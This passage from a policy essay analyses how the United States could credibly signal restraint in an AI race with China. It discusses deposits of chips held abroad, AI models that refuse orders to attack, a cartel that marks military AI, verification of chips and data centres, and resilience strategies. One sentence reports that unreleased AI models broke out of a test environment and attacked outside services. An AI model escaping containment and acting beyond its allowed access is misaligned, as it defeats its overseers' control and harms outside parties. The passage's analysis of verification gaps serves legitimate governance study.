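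A reducible cost is one that a government pays at the start and recovers by keeping its promise. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

### What the signal has to cost

The paper's appendix explains why some of these costs cannot reassure a rival. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 in a preventive war now. If the United States gains a decisive advantage, a restrained American government would gain nothing by exploiting it. An aggressive one would gain 0.5, and the rival would lose 0.5. The rival does not know which kind of government it faces.

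A sunk cost of 0.2 would not stop an aggressive U.S. government from exploiting its advantage later, because it would still gain 0.5 by doing so and could not recover the 0.2. Accepting the cost also wouldn't show that the government is restrained. A restrained government would accept a cost of at most 0.1 to avoid a war that would cost it 0.1. An aggressive one would accept up to 0.6, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 0.5. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

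A penalty for breaking a promise can reassure a rival if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. If that gain is 0.5, a penalty of 0.2 still leaves the government 0.3 ahead, and the rival should expect it to break the promise. A penalty of 0.5 or more leaves it nothing to gain. The rival then doesn't need to find out which kind of government it faces, because both kinds make the promise and keep it.

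Chips held abroad could meet this condition without relying on voters or world opinion, but an AI-rich economy could easily replace the chips, so the power shift problem returns. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might also try to take its property back by force, but it would have to overwhelm the rival and the host at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips.

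### Taking the option away

The United States could try to make aggression impossible, rather than merely unattractive, through what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI models that refuse to help attack another country even when the government orders them to. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also have to check that the United States had no secret models without these restrictions, and that the approved models were not helping to design weapons or build successors with weaker restrictions.

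The guarantee could also apply to weapons. An active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, would have to determine who had started a conflict, and either side might try to fool it. A missile that disabled itself over the rival's territory would need to detect only its own location, so it would be simpler to build and to agree on. But such limits reassure a rival only if they cover most of the arsenal, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything so drastic today.

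Even modest measures meant to reassure a rival can alarm it. For example, the Pentagon could promise Congress fuller reports on any secret weapons programme that uses AI. That would signal restraint, but as Patell and Guest point out, it could also lead rivals to expect such weapons.

### How much reassurance is enough

In the example, the rival loses 0.1 by attacking now and 0.5 if the United States later exploits its advantage, so it holds back as long as it puts the chance of exploitation at 20% or less. If it thinks there is a 25% chance that an aggressive government will be in power when the advantage arrives, it attacks, however sincere the present government is. (The appendix assumes that an attack always works. If it worked only half the time, the limit would be 40%.)

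These figures assume that the rival is certain the United States will get a decisive advantage. A real rival would probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it. Suppose the rival puts the chance of an American decisive advantage at 30%. It would hold back even if it thought that a government with the advantage was 60% likely to exploit it, because the overall chance of exploitation would be only 18%. Patell and Guest conclude that it is hard to make restraint credible to a rival that is certain of an American advantage, but much more feasible when the rival is realistically uncertain. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise of restraint also needs to hold only until then.

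Displays of capability can therefore make reassurance harder. If a demonstration raised a rival's estimate of the chance that the United States had a decisive advantage from 30% to 80%, the rival would hold back from attacking only if it thought the United States was less than 25% likely to exploit that advantage. A government planning such a demonstration has good reason to put its commitments in place first.

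Some Americans would object that their country owes its adversaries no such concession. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is for America's own benefit, because even a war that it won against a near-equal would be extremely damaging. At points in the Cold War, the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. The reply is weaker if war is unlikely, as Burdette and Demelash think it is. If they are right, a law on first strikes may still be worth having, but giving another country control over American chips looks harder to justify. Patell and Guest also concede that rivals might use the opportunity to press for commitments that have nothing to do with their survival.

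### Keeping military AI recognisable

The rival needs some way to check most of these commitments. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that this is possible for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are so similar and intertwined. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's armed forces, but inspectors of a general-purpose AI model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state used it. This access would create the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in other arms control, so Vaynman and Volpe reject an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

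They propose that the leading states and companies agree on standards to keep military AI recognisable. Members of this "AI cartel" would mark military systems cryptographically, run them on distinct hardware and isolated networks, and require them to make decisions in ways people can follow. Auditors would check for these features, and allies would have to adopt them to receive the members' military AI.

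Governments have separated military from civilian technology before, though not always on purpose. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join in for commercial reasons, because governments are large customers. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost up to $600 million a year outside the treaty.

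A state that wanted to hide a system would leave the mark off it. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members of the cartel will be tempted to cheat, and say that it can work only if secret leads are short and the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage over its rivals. A government considering preventive war over AI probably believes the opposite. The cartel may therefore do more to limit an arms race in drones and missiles than to calm fears of a decisive advantage.

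### Openness and secrecy in a race to superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also doubt that states can control AI in general, but think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. Inspectors would learn little about a country's armed forces if the country kept its training centres separate from the computers that run its military AI.

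In their view, secrecy would not make a race safe. If rivals can steal the leading project's results, its lead disappears. Otherwise, they have more reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that checks on compliance with a ban need not be perfect. They think that a superintelligence race would endanger even the winner, through war, loss of control over the AI, or a concentration of power that could end democracy at home. In their example payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

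The result depends heavily on how bad winning would be. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If a government expected to gain more by winning alone than by mutual restraint, as in RAND's prisoner's dilemma, it would race whatever it believed about the other. Some American advocates of a race plainly expect to gain more by winning.

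Inspectors, like would-be saboteurs, would also have to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial work. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checks would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

### What inspectors can check in 2026

Some verification methods already work. Officials who check where exported chips have gone can visit data centres and, to some extent, inspect them by video, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A less intrusive check would time a chip's replies to trusted servers in known places, since a distant chip cannot reply quickly. Existing technology would be enough for this, but export officials don't use it yet. Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of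 AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites 95% accuracy, but only with operators who were not trying to deceive the software.

Harder problems arise when both sides have secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data without revealing that data to one another. They used confidential computing, a feature of many new chips that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it. Harack thinks this protection is good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break it. The proposed remedy is a neutral data centre that both sides would guard and oversee, but nobody has built one.

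Other tools are still at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as evidence for later checks. Methods for proving which data went into a model need more work, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Chips that securely count their own calculations would be especially useful for a treaty, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Even if work began now, they would not be common before the 2030s.

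The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in August that by optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. It thinks a reliable international agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, and Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare for verification. One method it lists is an AI inspector that would examine a rival's secrets, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory. This resembles the pill that the generals take in *Conditional Recall*, but both governments would first have to trust the inspector.

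None of these checks helps with a data centre that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first part to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and could not trace 4.5 million of the chips to a particular company.

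Weapons are also harder to check than data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes workable ways to check some rules for data centres, but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. A rival may be able to learn where the United States trains its models well before it can check how American drones would use them.

### Reassurance through resilience

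Mazarr suggests a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which depends less on inspection, as an alternative to keeping the peace through threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its society and its AI industry hard to cripple. Mazarr argues that peace during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that a standing threat to sabotage the other side's AI reverses that logic.

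A state can build resilience without trusting anyone, which is an advantage over the signals that Patell and Guest study. A government that knows it could survive an AI-enabled attack and hit back relies less on its rival's promises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* for preparing to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

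Mazarr's plan assumes superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment that would tempt a rival to strike. The evidence since he wrote in February is mixed. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began rising faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August. Mazarr also predicted that smaller AI-caused harms might begin within months, and in July unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services. Both governments have reason to fear such incidents, which gives them something to cooperate on.

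Mazarr's plan also conflicts with verification, because it would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack. The control system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would instead gather every advanced AI chip into facilities that inspectors can monitor. China would have the most reason to worry about the sites that stayed hidden.
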